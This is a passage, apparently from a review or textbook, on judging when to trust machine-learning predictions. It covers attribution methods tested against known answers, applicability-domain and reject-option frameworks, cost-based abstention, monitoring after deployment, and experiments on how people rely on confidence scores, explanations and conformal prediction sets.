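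SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which look only at the area around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On image data, every method performed close to random guessing, but this test was hard because each feature was a single pixel.

A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can find out directly by changing it and running the model again. The formula in the paper implies that five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output when one feature moves by up to 5%, if the output never changes faster than the feature. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs for a similar chance. That is practical for most models, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

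The theorem does not rule out other uses of attribution. Using LIME to find the word "Posting" did not depend on completeness, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the methods they consider recover the effect of a change exactly when the model is linear. In the soil model, A's x1 is 1 below average and its attribution is -0.4, so the slope is 0.4.

### Tests against known answers

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model actually does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides this into two conditions: the scores should predict how the output changes when the input changes, and the changed inputs should be of a kind found in the training data. Interventional SHAP can fail the second condition when features are correlated.

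Heat maps did poorly in some early tests. Elton describes one in which researchers randomized many layers of a network and found that the saliency maps hardly changed, although the network had lost much of what it had learned. In another, researchers removed the pixels that several methods had marked as important, retrained the network, and found that those pixels were no more important than pixels chosen at random.

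Chemistry allows a stricter test, because researchers can define a task by whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) built a benchmark from real molecules with known reasons for each label, described in *B-XAIC Dataset*. They found limitations in existing attribution methods for graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links. However, an attribution that misses the expected atoms may still describe the network correctly, because a trained network can reach the right label for the wrong reason.

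Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided this difficulty by building 14 networks by hand. They set the weights so that each network detects one arrangement of atoms, and found no errors in tests on millions of molecules. Each network had two versions, which used different ways of combining the signals from individual atoms into one output. They applied seven attribution methods to the networks. A method got a perfect score for an arrangement if it ranked that arrangement's atoms above all the others in every molecule tested.

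| Method | Perfect scores out of 14, first version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency | 1 | 0 |
| Input × gradient | 1 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0 | 0 |

The best methods had high average scores, so a perfect score is a strict standard. In the second version, Integrated Gradients missed a twelfth perfect score because of two molecules. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, both designed for this type of network, mostly did no better than chance. A perfect score was easier to reach for the Shapley values, because Matuszek and colleagues tested them on at most 100 molecules containing each arrangement, compared with up to 10,000 for most other methods.

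Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that make identical predictions for every real molecule. Integrated Gradients explained one perfectly, but for the other it also credited atoms that don't matter, because that network performs redundant calculations on neighbouring atoms. They warn that their results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks. A developer can also deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading attributions.

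### Reporting an attribution and its uncertainty

Many of these problems are less serious if the developer states how they calculated the attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting this. *Robust Chemometric Machine Learning Framework for Screening-Stage Triage in Antidoping Urine Analysis* follows good practice by stating that its SHAP baseline comes from 200 randomly selected training samples. Without that information, a reader can't tell what each sample is compared with.

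The developer can also report how much the attributions vary. If the soil model's developer used only ten of the 100 training chemicals as reference cases, A's attribution for x1 would be -0.40 with a standard error of 0.12. Using all 100 would remove this error. For methods that rely on random sampling, the simplest check is to repeat the calculation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method 50 times per case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much attributions change when only the random seed changes. Differences smaller than this are not worth interpreting.

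Repeating the calculation doesn't show how much the attribution would change after retraining. For that, Caraker and colleagues train several models and average their attributions. If the gap between two features averages Δ and varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, they recommend at least

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, which keeps the chance of a reversed order to about 5%. When σ is four times Δ, that means 44 models. Features that are truly interchangeable come out as ties.

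Averaging the SHAP values of the 44 models gives the SHAP values of their average prediction, not those of any single model. A developer who uses that average prediction therefore gets an explanation that is both stable and accurate.

Another remedy is to give correlated features a joint attribution, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes. In the soil example, x1 and x2 together get -0.6 for A under either form of SHAP, and this total hardly changes after refitting. With only two features, the total is just the prediction minus the baseline, but it could be informative in a model with 50 features.

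Elton argues that a system should report uncertainty for its explanation as well as its prediction, and should warn the user when an input is outside its domain. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-Explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction, and quantifies the uncertainty of both.

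### Models that people can read directly

A developer can avoid needing attribution by choosing a model simple enough to read, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The soil formula shows the effect of any change in x1 or x2 for every chemical, without a baseline or random sampling.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can read for important decisions, and considers the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth. Elton replies that the best systems in many fields are deep networks, and that even heavily compressed networks for recognising photographs need at least 100,000 coefficients. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* also reports that simpler models often predict less well on complex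 molecular tasks.

A short formula is also hard to interpret if its features are. *Topological regression as an interpretable and efficient tool* gives the example of ALogP, a calculated measure of lipophilicity. ALogP helps predict solubility in water, but a chemist can't work back from a target ALogP to a particular structure. Fingerprints that record recognisable fragments are easier to relate to a structure.

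Choosing a readable model over a black-box one lowers accuracy on some problems but not others, so the developer can train both and compare their errors on the same held-out cases. If the readable model is about as accurate, there is little reason to use the black-box model, which needs LIME or SHAP to explain it.

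## Combining the three checks to decide whether to use a prediction

Someone acting on a prediction needs a rule for combining the three checks into one decision. Hanser, Barber and colleagues proposed a framework for this in chemistry in *Applicability domain: towards a more formal definition* (2016), and Elton made a related proposal for neural networks in 2020.

### Hanser's three stages

Hanser and colleagues observed that chemists used the term "applicability domain" for several different things. This confused users and made it almost impossible to compare the domains of different models. They divided the concept into three parts, which Hanser's slides present as questions to answer in order:

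1. **Applicability:** does the model apply to this compound? The model's designer sets the limits, for instance by excluding polymers, feature values outside the training range, or structural groups absent from the training set.
2. **Reliability:** is the prediction reliable enough for its purpose? The user sets this limit after looking at how close the nearest training compounds are, how good their measurements are, and how well the model predicted them in cross-validation.
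3. **Decidability:** does the evidence support a clear answer? The user sets this limit too. The answer is no if the nearest compounds conflict, if a forest's trees split evenly, or if the probability is too close to 50%.

A compound that fails at one stage goes no further, and the user learns which stage it failed. Without separate stages, different problems get the same name. For example, *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, a study of proteins that pump drugs out of cells, labels every compound with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 "out-of-domain". In Hanser's terms, those compounds are undecided. They may closely resemble the training compounds, while a compound with a probability of 0.9 may resemble none of them.

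The user sets two of the limits because the acceptable risk depends on the purpose. In the example on Hanser's slides, a model is 83% accurate. Someone using it to screen a million compounds can plan for about 170,000 errors, but someone assessing the safety of a single compound can't spread the risk across many compounds.

Jacob, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data*, applied all three stages to a model trained on 48 polyesters, and used SHAP to explain its predictions. For applicability, they required every structural feature of a new polymer to appear in the training set. For reliability, they measured the polymer's average similarity to the five nearest training polymers. They advise ignoring predictions below a similarity of 0.8, where the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated.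 This would exclude 19 of the 48 polymers. For decidability, they rejected predictions with probabilities near 50%.

They then made ten new polymers. Seven passed the applicability and reliability checks, and the model classified four of them correctly. The other three failed the applicability check despite being very similar to the training polymers overall, and the model got all three wrong. This suggests that the two checks detect different problems, but the evidence is weak, because if the four correct predictions had been spread at random among the ten polymers, there would still have been a one in six chance of all four falling among the seven that passed.

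A prediction interval can be used in both of the later stages. Its width helps assess reliability, and its position relative to the decision threshold helps assess decidability. Width alone doesn't determine decidability, because a wide interval can lie entirely on one side of the threshold and a narrow one can straddle it.

### Elton's explanation and warning light

Elton starts from the idea that people trust each other partly because they can explain their decisions. Elton proposes that a system should explain each decision, state its uncertainty about both the decision and the explanation, and show a warning light when the input lies outside its domain. It should also provide evidence that the explanation is related to the decision.

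Elton's example is a network that classifies lung nodules as cancerous or not and also scores visual attributes such as texture and roundness. The developers of two such networks presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. But one branch of each network produces the diagnosis and another produces the scores, and nobody had shown that the two were related. Elton suggests calculating, for each attribute A,

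R(A) = Σ MI(L_i, D) × MI(L_i, A),

where D is the diagnosis, L_i is the value of unit i in the last layer that the branches share, and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A high R(A) means that the same units carry information about both the attribute and the diagnosis. It doesn't prove that the network uses the attribute, because a unit can be correlated with the diagnosis without contributing to it. Elton therefore adds a second check, which is to train a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If it is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something else as well.

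The paper proposes this design without testing it. For the warning light, it suggests using the convex hull of the training inputs after reducing the number of features. The reduction has to be large, because even in 30 dimensions the hull excludes nearly every new image.

Hanser's framework puts the checks in order and gives each kind of failure its own outcome, but it doesn't include an explanation of the prediction. Elton's proposal includes an explanation and a test of its relevance, but no rule for when to withhold a prediction. Elton also proposed giving the uncertainty of explanations, but *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that they still generally come without uncertainty estimates. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) instead divides the uncertainty of a prediction among the features, so a doctor can see which features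 make the prediction uncertain and which tests to order first.

### A procedure for one prediction

The two proposals can be combined in five steps:

1. Validate the input. Check the units, the structure and the feature values, and confirm that the case is of a kind the model is meant for.
2. Check the domain, and stop if the input is outside it.
3. Compare the interval with the decision threshold, and stop if the interval crosses it.
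4. Review the attribution, if a mistake would be serious enough to justify an expert's time.
5. Act on the prediction, withhold it or measure the true value, and record which step decided the matter.

If a prediction must pass every step, the order of the steps affects the amount of work but not which predictions the user accepts. A computer can do most of the first three steps very quickly, so the expert reviews only the predictions that pass them.

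The order also matters because each step relies on the earlier ones. A value in the wrong unit can make an unusual chemical look ordinary. A user who doesn't check the domain first may trust a prediction interval whose width doesn't apply. An attribution for an input outside the domain explains a prediction that may be little more than a guess. For this reason, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends withholding attributions when uncertainty from lack of data is high, and telling the user instead that the model lacks relevant training.

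Finally, a fixed order gives the user a clear reason for each refusal. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish novelty rejection, where the input is unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where the input is familiar but the model can't determine the answer. More training cases of the new kind should help with novelty but may not help with ambiguity. They note that a separate filter placed before the model makes the reason for a rejection transparent and works with any model. But the filter can't use the model's output, so it usually detects only novelty. The interval in step 3 partly makes up for this.

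Each added check also raises more false alarms. If three independent checks each reject 5% of ordinary cases, together they reject about 14%.

An alternative is to merge the checks into one score. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) trains a second model to predict the size of the error from four signals, including Mahalanobis distance and two measures of uncertainty, and converts the result into a trust score from 0 to 100. The second model learns from labelled validation cases how much weight to give each signal, but it may be wrong about inputs unlike those cases. A single number also doesn't show why a score is low, which the system partly addresses by reporting how many features are outside their training range.

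### When the checks disagree

The checks measure different things, so a disagreement can help to identify the problem.

| Domain check | Interval | Attribution | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Narrow | Plausible | The interval's width comes from cases unlike this one | Withhold the prediction |
| Inside | Wide | Plausible | Noisy data, or similar cases with very different outcomes | Look at the nearest training cases, then measure |
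| Inside | Narrow | Implausible | An accidental pattern in the data, or a real mechanism the expert doesn't know | Change the feature and rerun the model; look for other cases with the same pattern |

A plausible attribution should not overrule a failed domain check, because the model can combine familiar features in a region where nobody has tested it. An implausible attribution may cast doubt on other predictions as well. If the model relies on a patient's identification number, all its predictions are suspect, including those nobody reviewed.

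### Verdicts on the four chemicals

The table shows the procedure applied to the soil example, with the leverage limit of 0.09, the 90% conformal intervals and the persistence threshold of 2.08.

| Chemical | Leverage | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0225, inside | 0.45 to 1.35, below the threshold | Not persistent |
| B | 0.013, inside | 1.33 to 2.23, crosses the threshold | Undecided, so measure |
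| C | 0.21, outside | 0.65 to 1.55, below the threshold | Withhold and measure |
| D | 0.0225, inside | 0.45 to 1.35, below the threshold | "Not persistent", which is wrong |

The user can classify A as not persistent because its prediction interval ends far below the threshold. Its attributions show only that both features are below average.

B is the most ordinary chemical of the four, and the model may be as accurate for it as usual, but that accuracy isn't enough to settle this question.

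Without the domain check, the user would have cleared C, because its whole interval lies below the threshold. C may break down quickly, but an interval based on more ordinary chemicals is not evidence that it does.

D passes every check because the model can't distinguish it from A. Only a measurement, or a chemist who recognised the extra group and knew that it slows breakdown, could catch the error.

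### A real counterpart of chemical D

*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) tested domain checks and prediction intervals on models for microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid in narrow channels. Most of these models predict the size of the droplets a device produces. All the data came from six public tables of past measurements.

In one test, Zhang trained a model on droplets made with several surfactants (soap-like additives) and fixed the model, the domain checks and the intervals before looking at the results for another surfactant, Triton X-100. All 87 new droplets were within the training range on every feature, so a range check accepted them all. None of the four domain checks had a significant benefit after correction for multiple tests. The average error was 19.8%, about 2.5 times the error when Zhang left out each of the other surfactants in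 turn. The 90% intervals contained only 45% of the true values.

Zhang attributes the failures to properties that affect how droplets form but are missing from the table, such as how quickly the surfactant reaches the droplet's surface. The Triton X-100 droplets are therefore like chemical D, except that an entire group of cases failed.

The checks did better when the difference was visible in the inputs. A second model predicted the sizes of 64 droplets from four outside sources, and 59% of the predictions were within 10 micrometres of the true size. Among the 26 that passed a nearest-neighbour check, 92% were that accurate. However, the check accepted every droplet from two sources and none from the other two, so it separated sources that resembled the training data from those that didn't, but gave no help in choosing between droplets from the same source. It also rejected 14 of the 38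 predictions that were within 10 micrometres.

### When a test is worth its cost

Whether to withhold a prediction depends on what a mistake would cost and what the alternative costs. Suppose an error costs 50 and a laboratory test costs 4, in any unit. If the chance of error is p, acting on the prediction costs 50p on average. That is less than 4 only when p is below 4/50, or 8%. This is Chow's rule, which goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. *Odds Law* (2026) states it in terms of being right: act only if the probability of a correct answer exceeds

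1 - (cost of abstaining / cost of an error),

which is 92% here.

If errors are normally distributed, the regression formula gives B about a 14% chance of being persistent. Clearing B without a test would cost about 7 on average, so the test is worth its cost of 4. If the test cost 10, the limit would be 20%, and clearing B would be cheaper than testing it, even though its interval crosses the threshold. The interval rule in step 3 is therefore a shortcut that suits some costs better than others. With normal errors, a chemical whose 90% interval ends at the threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding it, so the rule is slightly stricter than an 8% limit requires.

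The true values that fall outside a conformal interval can all be on the same side. A user who wants the true value to be above the interval no more than 8% of the time, on average, therefore needs either 92% coverage or a separately calibrated upper end.

The limit also depends on how often the alternative is wrong. If the test is wrong 2% of the time, referring a case costs 4 + 0.02 × 50 = 5, and the limit rises to 10%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of human review and the expert's error rate in its break-even calculation.

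The two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 50 to wrongly clearing a persistent chemical, 10 to wrongly calling a chemical persistent, and 4 to a laboratory test. The user should then clear a chemical if its chance of being persistent is below 8%, call it persistent if that chance is above 60%, and send it to the laboratory otherwise.

Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, so it doesn't replace the domain check. The regression formula gives C less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being persistent, but that figure assumes the model still holds for C. D's estimated chance is under 1 in 10,000, so under the rule we would accept the prediction that D is not persistent.

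### How many cases to answer

A user with many predictions can rank them by their estimated chance of error and withhold the worst. Plotting the error rate of the remaining predictions against the share of cases answered shows what each cut-off achieves. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the common version of this plot, called the error-reject curve. (Researchers often call the share answered "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.)

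The table gives an invented example with 1,000 chemicals and the same costs as before.

| Answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cost of errors | Cost of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |
| 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 700 | 13 | 1.9% | 650 | 1,200 | 1,850 |
| 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

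Withholding the worst 200 predictions cuts the total cost almost in half, even though the overall error rate of 7% is below the 8% limit, because the limit applies to each prediction rather than to the average. The worst 100 predictions contain 34 errors and the next 100 contain 16, so both groups are worth testing. The 100 after that contain only seven, so testing them costs more than it saves.

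In *Uncertainty-Aware Metabolic Stability Prediction with Dual-View Contrastive Learning* (2025), the accuracy of a model that predicts how well drugs withstand breakdown in the liver rose from 83.1% to 94.2% as the uncertainty cut-off tightened. This cut the error rate by about two thirds, but whether the stricter cut-off is worthwhile depends on how many molecules no longer get a prediction and how much it costs to test them.

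A perfect ranking would put all 70 errors last, so the model could answer 930 cases without a mistake. Rabanser divides the gap between a real curve and this ideal into five parts: noise in the data, the limits of the model, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Each has a different remedy. For example, repeated measurements reduce noise, and a more flexible model reduces the error from the model's limits.

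When a prediction is withheld, the case still needs an answer from another source. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that an abstention rate alone can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the cases passed on. If the laboratory can test only 100 chemicals a year and the cut-off refers 200, a queue forms, and the delay is one of the disadvantages of abstaining.

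### Uneven abstention

A model can have an acceptable overall abstention rate but still abstain often for one group. Suppose a lender's model withholds 85 of 1,000 predictions, or 8.5%. If 100 of the applicants belong to a group with few training cases, the model might withhold 40 of their predictions and only 45 of the other 900. That group would make up 10% of the applicants but 47% of those who have to wait for a manual review.

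Relaxing the cut-off for this group would reduce the delays but let through more errors, because the model has less evidence about its members. Collecting more data on them would address the cause. In either case, the lender has to report both the share answered and the error rate for each group, because a change that improves one can worsen the other.

An operator could also create such a gap on purpose. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while staying accurate overall. A lender could use this to avoid serving certain applicants and blame uncertainty. Because the manipulated model is right more often than its stated confidence implies, an auditor can detect the manipulation by comparing accuracy with confidence on cases with known answers, provided those cases include the affected group. Rabanser adds a cryptographic proof that the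 reported confidence comes from the model under audit.

### Monitoring the model in use

The developer set all the cut-offs on a particular dataset, so someone has to check whether they still work on new data. That check starts with a log of every prediction, which should record the input, the model version, the domain score, the interval, the decision, the step that determined it and, if it becomes known, the true value.

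In most systems, people measure true values mainly for the withheld cases, so they miss errors like D's, which are among the accepted cases. The user should also measure a random sample of accepted cases. With the costs used above, the sample should show whether the error rate among accepted cases is below 8%. If 36 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the user can rule out a rate of 8% or more with 95% confidence, since 0.92^36 is just under 0.05. Measuring 36 cases would cost 144 for the soil model.

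Such a sample can easily miss rare problems. If 1% of accepted chemicals were like D, 36 tests would give only a 30% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require 299 tests.

Two figures are worth tracking over time:

- **The share of inputs flagged as outside the domain.** This needs no true values, so it can reveal a change in the inputs almost at once. If the check normally flags 5% of inputs and the model receives 200 a month, the expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. A month with 20 or more deserves investigation.
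- **Interval coverage among the sampled cases.** This is slower and costs money, but it can reveal changes that the inputs don't show. Out of 50 measured cases, a 90% interval should contain about 45 true values, and 38 or fewer would be a clear warning.

The Triton X-100 droplets show why both are necessary. A range check would have flagged none of them. But the prediction intervals had a true coverage of 45%, so in a test of 20 droplets, about nine measured values would have fallen inside their intervals instead of the expected 18.

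The developer should decide in advance what will trigger retraining. Zhang counts a model as usable in a new setting while its error is at most 1.25 times the error measured during development. The soil model's typical error was 0.27 in development, so its limit would be 0.34. A sample of 36 chemicals is just large enough to apply this rule, because the typical error estimated from it would have a standard error of about 12%, roughly half the 25% increase the rule allows. If the error is within the limit but coverage has dropped, recalibrating the intervals may be enough. If the share of flagged cases has risen, the developer should measure some of them and add them to the training set.

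In Zhang's simulations, adding up to 20 new measurements brought the error back within the limit for 94% of groups with a new chemical composition and 90% of those from a new laboratory, but only 40% of those from a new device. (The 94% falls to 27% under a strict reading of the study's own rule about measurement noise.)

Zhang also tested whether the checks could show when to stop updating the model, switch to a new one or do a full recalibration. The task was to find a setting that produced a target droplet size. When a recalibration counted as five measurements, a rule based on signals such as interval width and recent errors needed 3.32 measurements on average, while always continuing to update needed 3.31. Perfect choices would have reduced the average to 2.77, but the rule couldn't identify them from the available signals.

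A retrained model needs a new domain cut-off and new calibration residuals, because the old ones were calculated for the old model. The developer should take the calibration cases from the random sample of accepted cases and must keep them out of training. Measurements of cases whose predictions were withheld are useful for training, but those cases are harder to predict than average, so calibrating on them would make the intervals for ordinary cases too wide.

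## How people respond to warnings, intervals and explanations

A domain warning, an interval or an attribution is useful only if it helps the person who sees it make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people a model's predictions, some of them wrong, and varying the accompanying information.

### Appropriate reliance

People rely appropriately on a model when they accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude and may have little to do with how well the model performs on a particular case. Someone may trust a model because it usually agrees with them, or distrust it and still have to use it.

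Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two users see its answers and can overrule them:

| User | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 76 | 18 | 78% |
| Ben | 72 | 6 | 86% |

Anna accepts 94 of the model's answers and Ben accepts 78, so a survey would probably find that Anna trusts the model more. But she would have done better by accepting every answer, which gives 80% accuracy. Ben catches 14 of the 20 errors, though he rejects a few more correct answers than Anna does.

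An experiment on appropriate reliance therefore has to record more than trust ratings or how often people agree with the model. It needs:

1. each participant's own answer before they see the model's, to show whether the advice changed it;
2. separate results for right and wrong predictions;
3. the accuracy of people alone, of the model alone and of the two together;
4. a comparison group that sees the same predictions without the warning, interval or explanation under test.

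A study also needs enough wrong predictions to measure over-reliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 360 responses to wrong predictions in each group. If one prediction in five is wrong, each group needs about 1,800 cases, and more if each person judges many cases, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

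Researchers can also ask users how much they trust a model without much changing how they rely on it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance was 34.8% among users who had to report their trust and 37.2% among those who didn't. Under-reliance was 40.7% and 42.0%, respectively.

### Confidence scores and attributions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts from each person's census record, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 people. For each person, they gave their own answer, saw information from a model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the workers saw the model's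 confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

Seeing the model's confidence scores affected when workers followed its predictions. Workers who saw a confidence above 80% switched to the model's answer more often than workers who saw no score, and those without scores followed the model about equally often at every level of confidence. But the scores did not improve final accuracy. On their own, workers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They were less accurate than the model even where its confidence was low, so when they rejected an uncertain prediction, their own answer was usually no better.

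In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a bar for each feature's Shapley value instead of a confidence score. They followed the model about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, and their final accuracy was no higher than without the bars. However, nine people judging 40 cases each saw only about 90 wrong predictions in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

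Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test. They had noticed that earlier studies reporting gains from explanations used models that were more accurate than the people they advised. In one of those studies, people working alone correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, the model classified 87.0% correctly, and people with the model's help classified 74.6% correctly. When the model is more accurate than the people, anything that persuades them to accept more of its predictions will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise errors.

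Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each condition. The workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had highlighted.

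On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted class gave 88%, which was not significantly different. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better when the model was wrong.

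The confidence score already contained much of the useful information. Of the model's eight errors on the beer reviews, seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A user who accepted all the predictions in the confident half and judged the other 25 reviews unaided, with the usual accuracy of 82%, would score about 89%, as the confidence group did. This assumes that the uncertain reviews were no harder for people than the rest. An explanation could improve on that score only by helping people judge the uncertain reviews or spot the model's rare confident mistakes.

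*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also shows why users' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the accuracy of their decisions. Some workers saw explanations that came from a person instead of LIME and covered a second answer when the model was unsure. In the beer-review task, 70% of these workers called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. For the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. In neither task were the workers who saw these explanations significantly more accurate than those who saw only confidence.

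A medical experiment suggests that a model's prediction can itself improve diagnosis. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed strep throat with a model's advice and one of three kinds of supporting information: the model's performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or examples. They identified between 60% and 62% of the sick patients with each kind, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. Feature contributions were no more helpful on this measure than performance figures.

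Wider surveys find no reliable benefit. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. The interventions tested improved it in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so these counts are weak evidence about professionals. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, in which neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and models performed together. Such an average can hide differences between tasks, for example between beer and book reviews.

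### Clinicians advised by a biased model

In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, most of the students who had trusted the wolf classifier stopped trusting it once they saw that it relied on snow. A randomized study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, tested whether clinicians would respond the same way.

According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. They were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases had no prediction, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Some predictions came from a standard model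 and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the problem visible by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

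This study provides stronger evidence than the wolf experiment because it involved 457 clinicians, measured their diagnoses instead of their stated trust, and included an unbiased model for comparison. The task was also close to the clinicians' own work, though they read written cases and were not responsible for a real patient.

Even when people react to a suspicious feature, they may not make better decisions. In an experiment Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanation gave people a reason to doubt the recommendation but did not show whether it was wrong.

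### Prediction sets

The best experimental support for showing uncertainty comes from Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They registered their main comparisons in advance and recruited 450 online workers for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and saying what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The two kinds of set had nearly the same coverage, and the workers knew the coverage.

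People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three fixed options in all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given fixed options. They were also more accurate than people without help, but they weren't consistently faster.

| Task | Model's top answer right | Average size of conformal set | Stated coverage | Answers chosen from conformal set | Answers chosen from fixed set |
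|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Conformal sets are shorter on average than fixed ones, and their length indicates the model's uncertainty. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. The advantage of conformal sets was largest when the set contained a single answer, which was in effect a recommendation. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method on the emotion task, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers and accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because there were fewer single-answer sets.

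One study suggests that the varying lengths of conformal sets may help people judge when to trust a set, because people chose from the sets about as often as the sets were stated to contain the true answer. But similar percentages don't show that people rejected the right sets. Someone could reject 8% of the sets while the true answer was missing from a different 8%. Someone with no other knowledge does best by choosing from the set every time.

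Conformal sets helped people, but on the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer alone was still more accurate than people using the sets. On photographs, people using the sets were more accurate overall than the model alone. But for objects the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

No group saw one answer with a calibrated probability, so it remains unclear whether a set is the best way to show the same uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. In the skin sensitization example, a model gave "weak" a probability of 0.50 and "strong" 0.42, and the prediction set was "weak, strong". A user who sees the probabilities can take into account how serious each mistake would be, but a user who sees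 only the set can't tell whether "strong" is nearly as likely as "weak" or barely made the cut-off.

Cresswell and colleagues also studied only members of the public doing classification tasks, so their results don't show how a chemist would use a range such as 21 to 170 days.

### Recent studies of uncertainty and model limits

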